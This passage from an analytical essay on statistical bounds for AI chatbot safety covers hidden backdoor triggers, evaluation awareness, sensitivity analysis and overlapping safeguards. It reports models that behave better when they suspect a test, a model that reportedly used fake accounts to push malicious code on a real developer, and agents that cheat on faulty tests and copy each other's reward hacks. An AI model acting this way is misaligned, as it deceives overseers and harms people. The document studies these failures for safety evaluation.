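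Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts and in 20% of deployment prompts, and always causes a failure. A company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The expected error for one of the two models is at least 4.5 percentage points by Srivastava's formula. If the company sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for the test population, but the failure rate in deployment is 20%.

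#### When the result applies

More tests help once their number approaches 1/ε. If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 test prompts, Srivastava calculates that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of including it. If it appears in one of every 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 tests.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Srivastava says it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. It also assumes that the model gives no sign of the trigger on other prompts. In practice, a model that fails on one kind of prompt may behave slightly oddly on similar ones, which a tester could investigate.

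The corresponding limit for testers who choose each prompt based on earlier responses is far weaker, at (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), or about 0.0002 percentage points in this example. The proof places the trigger at random among all possible prompts, so it is as rare in deployment as in the tests. Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a common trigger from such a tester. Deployment prompts carry a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and no tester without the key can find one in feasible time. Someone has to plant such a trigger, so the problem comes more from attackers than from changes in traffic.

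#### Ways out

The reweighting assumption would rule out the example. If no kind of prompt becomes more than twice as common, a trigger in one of every 100,000 test prompts appears in at most two of every 100,000 deployment prompts. But the company can't confirm the assumption from its logs unless it knows what to count. Logs sorted by topic wouldn't reveal a trigger that depends on the date or the formatting.

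Sampling live responses helps much more. If the trigger is present in 20% of live traffic and always causes a failure, a random sample of 14 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But any failure found this way will already have reached a user.

If the company has access to the model's internals, it can also estimate the triggered share of traffic with a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal activations, in this case to detect whether the trigger is active. Suppose a probe catches 90% of triggered prompts, has a specificity of 99%, and flags 4% of live traffic. The correction used earlier for a judge of known accuracy gives a triggered share of (0.04 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 3.4%. Using this as *d* in the new-traffic bound gives 5.5% for the chatbot.

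It is hard to see how anyone could measure a probe's detection rate for a trigger that nobody has found. Srivastava also derives a sample size for estimating the full failure rate with a probe, but the proof uses test prompts to estimate how often triggered responses fail, and those prompts contain almost no triggers.

### Models that suspect a test

Deployment differs from testing by its nature, because in deployment the model is usually not being tested. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only when tested, even if nobody has planted a trigger.

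The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). When Anthropic released the model in November, it said that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported.

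The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test, and that suspicion may not have changed its behavior. There is also no matching figure for deployment. If the model also suspects a test in 96% of its conversations with real users, the tests reproduce its usual state quite well. If it almost never does, only 4% of the test runs show the model as users will meet it.

Suppose the chatbot had the same suspicion in 96% of 10,000 tests, and none of its responses were unsafe. Only 400 tests would then show how it behaves without the suspicion, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75% on its rate of unsafe responses in that state, instead of 0.03%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the 400 prompts are probably the ones that look least like tests, and because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's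 tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

#### Effects on behaviour

Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which an investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is stronger evidence than the 96%, but it doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous. The post objects that Anthropic reports neither this nor the size of the effect.

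A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. The model was known to cheat on the task used. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%.

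If that result holds more widely, tests that look like tests make the model seem safer than it is. But it comes from a single task, chosen because it had been revealing before, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a benchmark may also affect it differently from its own suspicion. The result does point in the same direction as the earlier experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn (2025) also describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

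Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

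Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since it may be behaving well because of that suspicion. Anthropic says its auditing before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Newer models have behaved better in such tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Good results in tests that the model recognises can't settle this, because both explanations predict them. Experiments that vary whether the model believes it is being tested could settle it, as could observations of real use.

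#### The chatbot's assumption

One assumption on the chatbot's list is that it behaves with users as it did in the test. Without any version of that assumption, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%, however many tests it has passed. The company has some evidence for this assumption, because the test used prompts from real users, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would.

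A gradual release would provide better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of advanced models should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Suppose the company first offers the new version to a random 1% of users, including those in the new country. If reviewers read 600 random responses from the first month and find them all safe, the failure rate in the pilot is at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't depend on how the chatbot behaves in tests or on how this month's prompts compare with last month's. It applies to the full release only if the other 99% of users send similar prompts and the model responds to them in a similar way.

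The pilot also exposes real people to the risk. At ten million responses a year, 1% of users receive about 8,300 a month. If the failure rate were as high as 7.1%, about 590 of those would be unsafe.

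## Sensitivity analysis: how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails

The chatbot's 7.1% bound for next month holds even if every response to a new kind of prompt is unsafe. Few people would expect that, but nobody has tested the chatbot on these prompts, so the company can't assume that it fails on them at the usual rate. The company can work out how often the chatbot would have to fail on these prompts before its overall rate of unsafe responses exceeded the operator's 5% limit. The answer is a *breakdown point*, the smallest violation of an assumption at which a conclusion no longer follows. People can then debate whether a violation that large is plausible.

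### Smoking and the hidden factor

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. Sceptics replied that some unmeasured characteristic, X, might cause the cancer and also make people more likely to smoke. Without a controlled experiment on people, nobody could rule X out. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out how strong X would have to be to explain the difference.

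Suppose smoking has no effect on cancer, and X multiplies the risk by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have X, the ratio of their cancer rates is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀)

This never exceeds either *k* or *p*₁/*p*₀. To produce a ninefold difference, X must therefore raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be 60 times as common among them, which means at most one non-smoker in 60 could have it. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody could suggest a candidate for X and that anyone was very unlikely to find one.

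They needed different evidence to answer other objections. Joseph Berkson had suggested that the non-smokers who entered the studies were unusually healthy. If that explained the difference in death rates between smokers and non-smokers, the difference should have shrunk as the studies went on, but the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) traces the idea of a breakdown point to the 1959 paper, although Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995. They studied data in which an unknown share of the observations comes from the wrong population, and found the largest share at which the data still rule out some answers. Jörg Stoye later extended the definition to any claim about the quantity of interest.

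### Rosenbaum's bounds

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version that also allows for sampling error. Researchers pair each person who received a treatment with an untreated person who matches them on everything measured. Without hidden bias, either person in a pair was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum lets their odds of treatment differ by a factor of up to Γ (gamma), so the chance that a particular one of them was treated is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). For each Γ, the researcher calculates how likely the observed result could be if the treatment did nothing. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) defines the "sensitivity value" as the smallest Γ at which the result is no longer statistically significant.

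Suppose hospitals choose whether to switch on a chatbot safeguard, and a researcher pairs similar hospitals that chose differently. In each of 20 pairs, only the hospital without the safeguard had a serious incident. If the safeguard did nothing, the probability of this result is at most (Γ/(1 + Γ))²⁰, where Γ is the most that hidden differences could multiply one hospital's odds of using the safeguard relative to the other's. This bound reaches 5% when Γ is about 6.2, so hidden differences could explain the result only if they changed those odds about sixfold. They would also have to predict incidents almost perfectly, because the calculation puts no limit on how strongly they do so.

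### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit both links. Let RR be the observed risk ratio, meaning the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. Let *s* be the largest factor by which the hidden cause changes the risk, and *t* the largest factor by which its frequency differs between the groups. The hidden cause can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

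*B* = *st* / (*s* + *t* − 1)

The proof makes no assumption about how common the hidden cause is, or whether there are several. Because *B* is never larger than *s* or *t*, both *s* and *t* must be at least RR, as Cornfield and colleagues required. Under the new formula, the larger of the two must also reach a higher threshold.

That threshold is the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define as the strength that both links need if they are equally strong. Setting *s* = *t* = E and *B* = RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, so

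E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, the researcher inverts it first. In the paper's main example, infants who received only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who received only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for smoking. The E-value is 7.26, so smoking would have to be very strongly linked to both feeding and death to explain the whole difference. If smoking made death four times as likely and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, *B* would be 1.6 and the ratio after adjusting for smoking would still be at least 2.4.

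Statistical significance is no guide to this kind of robustness. VanderWeele and Ding compare two other findings about breastfeeding. The association between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia had a *p*-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The association with less ovarian cancer in mothers had a higher *p*-value, 0.006, but also a higher E-value, 3.4.

#### A fourfold drop after a safeguard

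Suppose a company's logs contain 80 unsafe outputs per 10,000 in the month before it added a safeguard, and 20 per 10,000 in the month after. The risk ratio is 4, so the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5. A hidden cause could explain the whole drop if it was about 7.5 times as common before the safeguard and made unsafe outputs about 7.5 times as likely. A cause that was only five times as common would have to make unsafe outputs 16 times as likely. If the company tested 10,000 responses in each month, the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.5, which gives an E-value of about 4.3.

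Even a cause of that strength would usually explain much less. Suppose people trying to break the safeguards sent 15% of prompts in the first month and 2% in the second, and their prompts caused failures 7.5 times as often as others. That change alone would cut the failure rate by a factor of only about 1.7. A fourfold cut would require them to send every prompt in the first month and 13% in the second. VanderWeele and Ding also point out that a rare hidden cause biases a result less than the E-value allows for.

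But a cause with an effect much smaller than 7.5 is enough if it coincided exactly with the safeguard. If the company also updated the model that day, the old model wrote every response before the change and none after it, so *t* is infinite and *B* equals *s*. An update that cut failures fourfold by itself would then explain the whole drop. The company should check what else changed before relying on an E-value. It could also switch the safeguard on for a random half of users, which would make an E-value unnecessary.

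*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming specific hidden causes and comparing the E-value with the associations found for measured causes. The company's E-value of 7.5 is a demanding requirement if no measured difference between users changes its failure rate more than threefold, but it is less reassuring if some change the rate twentyfold.

### The chatbot's breakdown point

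For the launch, suppose that new traffic fails at *r* times the rate of tested traffic. With a share *d* of new traffic and an upper bound *U* on last month's failure rate, next month's rate is at most

*U* × (1 − *d* + *dr*)

For the chatbot, *U* is 2.25% and *d* is 5%:

| *r* | Highest failure rate for new traffic | Highest overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.7% |
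| 10 | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| 25 | 56% | 4.95% |
| 44 | 100% | 7.1% |

The bound exceeds the operator's 5% limit once *r* reaches about 25, at which point about 57% of responses to new traffic are unsafe. Adding a quarter of a percentage point to *U* for sampling error lowers this threshold to about 21.

### Varying two assumptions at once

The breaking value of 25 assumes that the judge detects at least 80% of unsafe responses. If it detects fewer, *U* is higher and a smaller *r* is enough to break the limit. In Masten and Poirier's terms, the *robust region* is the set of combinations of assumptions that support a conclusion, and the *breakdown frontier* is the boundary between that region and the combinations that leave the conclusion uncertain.

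Their example uses data on the wages of former child soldiers in northern Uganda. They relax the assumptions that becoming a soldier was effectively random and that soldiering would not change anyone's rank in the wage distribution. Sufficiently weak conclusions still hold when both assumptions fail to some extent. Some stronger conclusions still hold if ranks change, but may not if recruitment was not random.

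The chatbot's frontier comes from recalculating *U* for each judge detection rate:

| Judge detection rate | Upper bound on last month's rate | Breaking *r* if 5% of traffic is new | Failure rate of new traffic at that *r* | Breaking *r* if 10% of traffic is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.25% | 25 | 57% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.40% | 23 | 54% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3.00% | 14 | 43% | 8 |

Even if the judge missed four in five unsafe responses, new traffic would have to be 14 times as bad as tested traffic to break the limit. Replacing the assumed judge with a perfect one would raise this multiple only from 25 to 26. If new traffic were no worse than tested traffic, the detection rate would have to fall below 7% to break the limit. The share of new traffic matters much more, since doubling it to 10% lowers the multiple slightly more than cutting the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.2.

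The next test should therefore use prompts from the new country, and a small one is enough. If reviewers read ten random responses to these prompts and find them all safe, the failure rate on such prompts is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. That is well below the breaking rate in every row, provided new traffic stays at 5%. Human reviewers should label the responses, because the judge may be worse in an unfamiliar language, and any failures it missed would lower the estimate of *r*.

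Each claim has its own frontier. For an operator with a 3% limit, the breaking *r* is about 8 when the detection rate is 0.8, and 1 when it is 0.2. A 2% limit has no robust region, because the 200 unscored responses alone could account for the full 2%. The failure rate may still be below 2%, as Masten and Poirier note for similar cases, but the company can't conclude that it is. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026), which studies the efficiency of firms, also gets useful frontiers from weaker conclusions, such as that a firm is at least 70% efficient.

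### Choosing a plausible range for *r*

One guide to whether *r* could reach its breaking point is how much failure rates differ between the known kinds of prompt. It is safer to compare the rates themselves than their ratios. In the earlier example, the chatbot failed on 10% of questions about a child's dose, the worst known kind of prompt, while the claim breaks at a failure rate of 57%. The 10% is about 50 times the overall rate of 0.2%, but that doesn't rule out a claim that breaks at an *r* of 25, because *r* multiplies 2.25%, the highest rate that last month's evidence allows, and 50 times that is more than 100%. The company should also have people label any unscored responses in the worst category, since these could raise the 10%.

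#### Using past surprises

A company that has launched in new places before can use those launches to judge how wrong its assumption might be. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) does something similar for studies of policies that only some places adopt. Economists often compare how outcomes change in places with and without the policy, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Data from before the policy show how far the trends differed then. Rambachan and Roth assume that any later departure from parallel trends is at most M̄ times the largest earlier one, and recalculate the effect for several values of M̄. They consider this assumption reasonable when the disturbances before and after the policy are likely to be similar in size, and suggest 1 as a natural benchmark for M̄ when there are similar numbers of periods before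 and after. In an example in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), the conclusion that a policy had a positive effect fails when M̄ reaches about 2.

Suppose new traffic in the chatbot's three earlier launches failed at 2, 3 and 6 times the rate of existing traffic. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1, so the largest excess is 6 − 1 = 5. With an M̄ of 1, *r* can be as high as 6, which gives an overall bound of 2.8%. With an M̄ of 2, *r* can be as high as 11, and the bound rises to 3.4%. The bound reaches the 5% limit at an M̄ of about 4.9.

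*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) considers replacing the largest past violation with an average. The average excess in the three launches is 2.7, so the limit would break at an M̄ of about 9. This doesn't make the chatbot any safer, because the limit still breaks at an *r* of 25. Readers need to know what M̄ multiplies to judge whether 9 is large.

This method fails if the earlier data show no violations. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that the assumption then allows no later violation, whatever the value of M̄. Three launches without any excess would imply that the fourth can't have one either. This is more likely to mislead when samples are small, so the company should multiply the upper confidence limit on the past excess by M̄, instead of the estimate. Rambachan and Roth also allow for noise in the earlier data.

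*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) extrapolates from past violations only if they are below a limit the researcher has chosen. A company could likewise refuse to forecast the next launch from earlier ones if any of those went worse than a limit it had set.

#### Asking experts

Doctors and translators who know the new country may foresee problems that no past launch revealed, such as a medicine sold there at twice the usual strength. They can also assign probabilities to different values of *r*. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) replaces a worst-case limit on violations with a prior, a probability distribution for what the researcher believes before seeing the results, which can give more informative conclusions. If the experts assign a 2% probability to *r* being above 25, someone who shares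 their view and accepts the other assumptions can be 98% sure that the 5% limit holds.

Someone who doesn't share the experts' prior learns only what the experts think. The company should ask the experts for their estimates before telling them the value at which the conclusion fails, so that they aren't tempted to settle just below it. Kwon and Roth also describe setting the prior from earlier periods, but this needs many periods, and three launches are too few.

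### When the unseen is worse than anything seen

We can't be sure from the logs that new traffic will resemble past surprises. The chatbot may never have encountered the local name of a common medicine, or the new prompts may contain a hidden trigger of the kind Srivastava describes. Multiplying the figure from the worst past launch by two or five doesn't help if the next failure has a different cause. Cornfield and colleagues faced a similar objection, because a candidate for X could exist even if they hadn't thought of one.

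The objection is decisive against a company that picks an M̄ of 1 and presents the result as certain. It is weaker against a breakdown point, which is a calculation of what would have to be true for the conclusion to fail and doesn't depend on any forecast. Someone who thinks the new country could be more than 25 times as bad can reject the 5% claim and use the 7.1% bound instead.

The company can also limit how much new traffic it accepts, an option that Cornfield and colleagues lacked. If it keeps new traffic below 2.8% of the total, the overall rate stays within 5% even if every response to new traffic is unsafe. This still depends on the assumptions behind the 2.25%. The limit also controls only the average rate, so it doesn't protect users in the new country.

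### Reporting a breakdown point or a range

The company could publish a range, such as "between 0.19% and 3.3% if new traffic fails at most ten times as often as tested traffic", or a breakdown point, such as "at most 5% unless new traffic fails more than 25 times as often". Masten and Poirier point out that, with unlimited data, knowing the range for every assumed multiple would give the breakdown point for every conclusion, and vice versa. With finite data, the statistical work differs because an analyst reporting breakdown points puts a margin of error around the frontier instead of around the failure rate.

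A range depends on the *r* that its author chose. The 3.3% figure doesn't show whether the result would exceed the 5% limit at an *r* of 11 or only at 40. An author who wants a reassuring result can choose a small *r*. This is a common complaint about sensitivity analysis, and VanderWeele and Ding designed the E-value to answer it.

A breakdown point removes that choice but doesn't show how bad the outcome can be on either side of it. When *r* is just below 25, the 5% claim is still true, although more than half of the responses in the new country could be unsafe. When *r* is just above 25, the claim fails by a tiny amount. The breakdown point also depends on the 5% limit, so it is of little use to an operator with a different limit, and it includes no estimate of how likely a large *r* is.

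The company can avoid the choice by publishing the formula, 2.25% × (0.95 + 0.05*r*), along with its evidence about *r*. An operator with a 3% limit can then work out that its claim fails if *r* exceeds about 8, which is close to the factor of 6 in the worst of the three earlier launches.

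## Combining several safeguards without assuming independence

The chatbot's bounds so far count every unsafe response, even those another check might stop before a user sees them. Suppose the company adds three checks. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text, misses 1% of unsafe responses. A monitor, a large language model that reads the whole conversation, misses 2%. A rule checker, an ordinary program that compares responses with the written guidelines, misses 5%. An unsafe response reaches the user only if all three miss it.

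Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. This is correct if the misses are independent, meaning a response that gets past the classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor or the rule checker. With no assumption about how the misses overlap, the upper bound is 1%, a thousand times higher.

### The Boole–Fréchet bounds

Of 10,000 unsafe responses, the classifier misses 100, the monitor 200 and the rule checker 500. Any response that gets past all three is among the classifier's 100, so at most 1% get past all three. The figure reaches 1% if the monitor and the rule checker also miss those same 100. For *n* safeguards with miss rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general rule is

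max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

The lower end holds because the chance that at least one safeguard works can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of working. For the chatbot, the lower end is zero. The lower and upper ends are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which Salako (2025) describes as sharp in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*.

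Independence matters much less when any single failure causes harm. Suppose an assistant that renews prescriptions picks the wrong patient 1% of the time, the wrong medicine 2% of the time and the wrong dose 5% of the time. Then

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

The upper end is 8%, which the assistant reaches if no prescription has more than one error. Assuming the errors are independent gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 7.8%. Few people would think a difference of 0.2 percentage points justifies the extra assumption.

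Salako also derives sharp bounds for cases in between, where harm requires at least *k* of *n* failures. If the company released a response whenever two of its three checks passed it, up to 3% of unsafe responses could get through. The rate reaches 3% when the classifier's 100 misses and the monitor's 200 are all different responses, and the rule checker misses all 300. If the checks failed independently, 0.17% would get through.

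### A limit on how far the misses overlap

Misses can overlap just because some unsafe responses are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 2% of unsafe responses are polite, well organised and wrong about a dose. Two checks each miss a random half of these, independently of each other, and miss nothing else. Each check misses 1% of unsafe responses, so multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.01% get past both. But a quarter of the hard responses get past both checks, which is 0.5% of all unsafe responses, or 50 times as many.

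The chain rule of probability allows for any amount of overlap:

P(all miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(monitor misses what the classifier missed) × P(rule checker misses what both missed)

If the monitor misses at most 30% of what the classifier missed, and the rule checker misses at most 30% of what both missed, the result is at most 1% × 30% × 30%, or 0.09%. If 0.2% of the chatbot's ten million responses a year are unsafe, the checks have 20,000 unsafe responses to catch:

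| Assumption about the later checks | Share of unsafe responses that all three miss | Number reaching users each year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (2% and 5%) | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| Each misses at most 10% of what earlier checks missed | at most 0.01% | at most 2 |
| At most 30% | at most 0.09% | at most 18 |
| At most 50% | at most 0.25% | at most 50 |
| No limit | at most 1% | at most 200 |

#### Measuring the limit

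To find an upper limit on the monitor's miss rate, the company runs it on unsafe responses that the classifier missed. If the monitor is tested on nine such responses and catches them all, its miss rate on them is at most 30%, with 95% confidence. To support the same limit, the company needs 14 responses if the monitor misses one, and 24 if it misses three.

Finding these responses takes the most work. The classifier misses one unsafe response in 100, so finding nine that it missed requires testing about 900 unsafe responses. The limit for the rule checker requires nine responses that both the classifier and the monitor missed. Finding those requires about 3,000 unsafe responses if the monitor misses 30% of what the classifier missed, and 45,000 if it misses only 2%.

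For about the same effort, the company could run all three checks together on 3,300 unsafe responses. If none got past all three, the rule of three would support the 0.09% bound with no assumption about overlap. Measuring each step separately saves work mainly when testers can search for responses that get past the classifier, instead of waiting for them to turn up. But the company then has to assume that these responses are as hard for the other checks to catch as the classifier's ordinary misses.

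Estimating the joint miss rate, rather than only bounding it, requires observing some joint misses. With one observed joint miss, the 95% upper bound is 4.7 times the observed rate, and with ten it is 1.7 times. At a true rate of 0.09%, observing ten joint misses would take about 11,000 unsafe responses.

Directly supporting the figure of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 unsafe responses with no joint miss, but the company has found only 20 so far. Butler and Finelli raise the same difficulty for critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

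### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to get very reliable systems from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Predictions of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

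Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

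Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs if failures are independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programs failed together as often as the Boole–Fréchet bound allows. One program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs. Two from California, which failed on 427 and 1,368 inputs overall, both failed on all 71. If the three programs failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which all three fail would be about 0.00004.

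Shared mistakes were often subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs, and another program with the same mistake failed on all 37 of them.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that its programming process was casual, its problem too small and its acceptance tests too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later study, in which programmers fixed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of programs shared an identical fault among them.

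In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the later study had tested for joint failures. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, used methods close to the critics' and also rejected independence.

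Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, since they and the NASA team had measured joint failures and their critics hadn't. But they never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program.

#### The same task for AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed, compared with 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

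Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. It worked best against errors that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But some groups did fail 419 times, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

### Designing for common causes

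In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers look for such causes and change the design to remove them or make them rarer.

They also put the remaining ones into the calculation. A widely used method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every redundant copy, and that the rest are independent. For two copies that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

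β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If *p* is 1% and β is 10%, the chance that both copies fail is 0.11%, compared with 0.01% under independence. The shared cause accounts for 0.1 percentage points of this, so a third copy would hardly help. The model gives a single figure because it still assumes independence for everything outside the shared cause. When engineers know too little about dependence to choose a model, they can calculate bounds instead. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for doing this.

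### Safeguards built on the same model

Language models introduce a common cause of failure. If the company builds its monitor on the same base model as the chatbot, and that model has learned a wrong dose, the chatbot will recommend the dose and the monitor will approve it. Using a different company's model for the monitor helps only partly, because models from different companies make many of the same errors when used as judges.

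Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much variety helps, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30%.

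*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine guarantees for AI agents, such as a care robot controlled by a language model. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks that the robot is certified for the conditions around it, and a third controls its movements. Each layer guarantees something that the next layer assumes. The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold.

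In an illustration by Bensalem and colleagues, three layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The system is safe at least 77% of the time if nothing is assumed about how the layers depend on each other, and 78.7% if they are independent. Bensalem and colleagues prefer the chain rule, which uses each layer's success rate on the cases that earlier layers handled correctly. If these rates are 94% and 96% for the second and third layers, the system is safe 85.7% of the time. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to estimate such rates for language-model agents.

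They warn that several layers built on the same base model could all fail at once. They say that assuming independence would then only overestimate the risk, which is true of their design because failures affect fewer cases when they coincide than when they are spread out. But harm gets past the chatbot's three checks only if all of them miss it, so with the same overlap, assuming independence would greatly underestimate the risk.

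The paper also presents one formula as a lower bound on safety when it is an upper bound. The formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the 77%, which overcounts the cases in which all three fail. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0%, while the exact figure is 82.6%.

They suggest reducing the overlap by basing the movement layer on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model. They think it would help less to use a different language model for each layer, partly because every layer would still process the same plan. By this reasoning, the chatbot's rule checker may add more protection than we would expect from its 5% miss rate, because it doesn't use a language model. It will still miss any danger that the guidelines leave out.

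### Agents that copy one another

Safeguards can also become dependent while they are running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

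Suppose a company relies on two such agents, and harm occurs only if both cheat. If the company tests each agent alone and multiplies their cheating rates, it estimates the probability that both cheat as 7% × 7%, or about 0.5%. But if one agent sees the other's accepted cheat, that probability is 7% × 94%, or about 6.6%, close to the Boole–Fréchet maximum of 7%.

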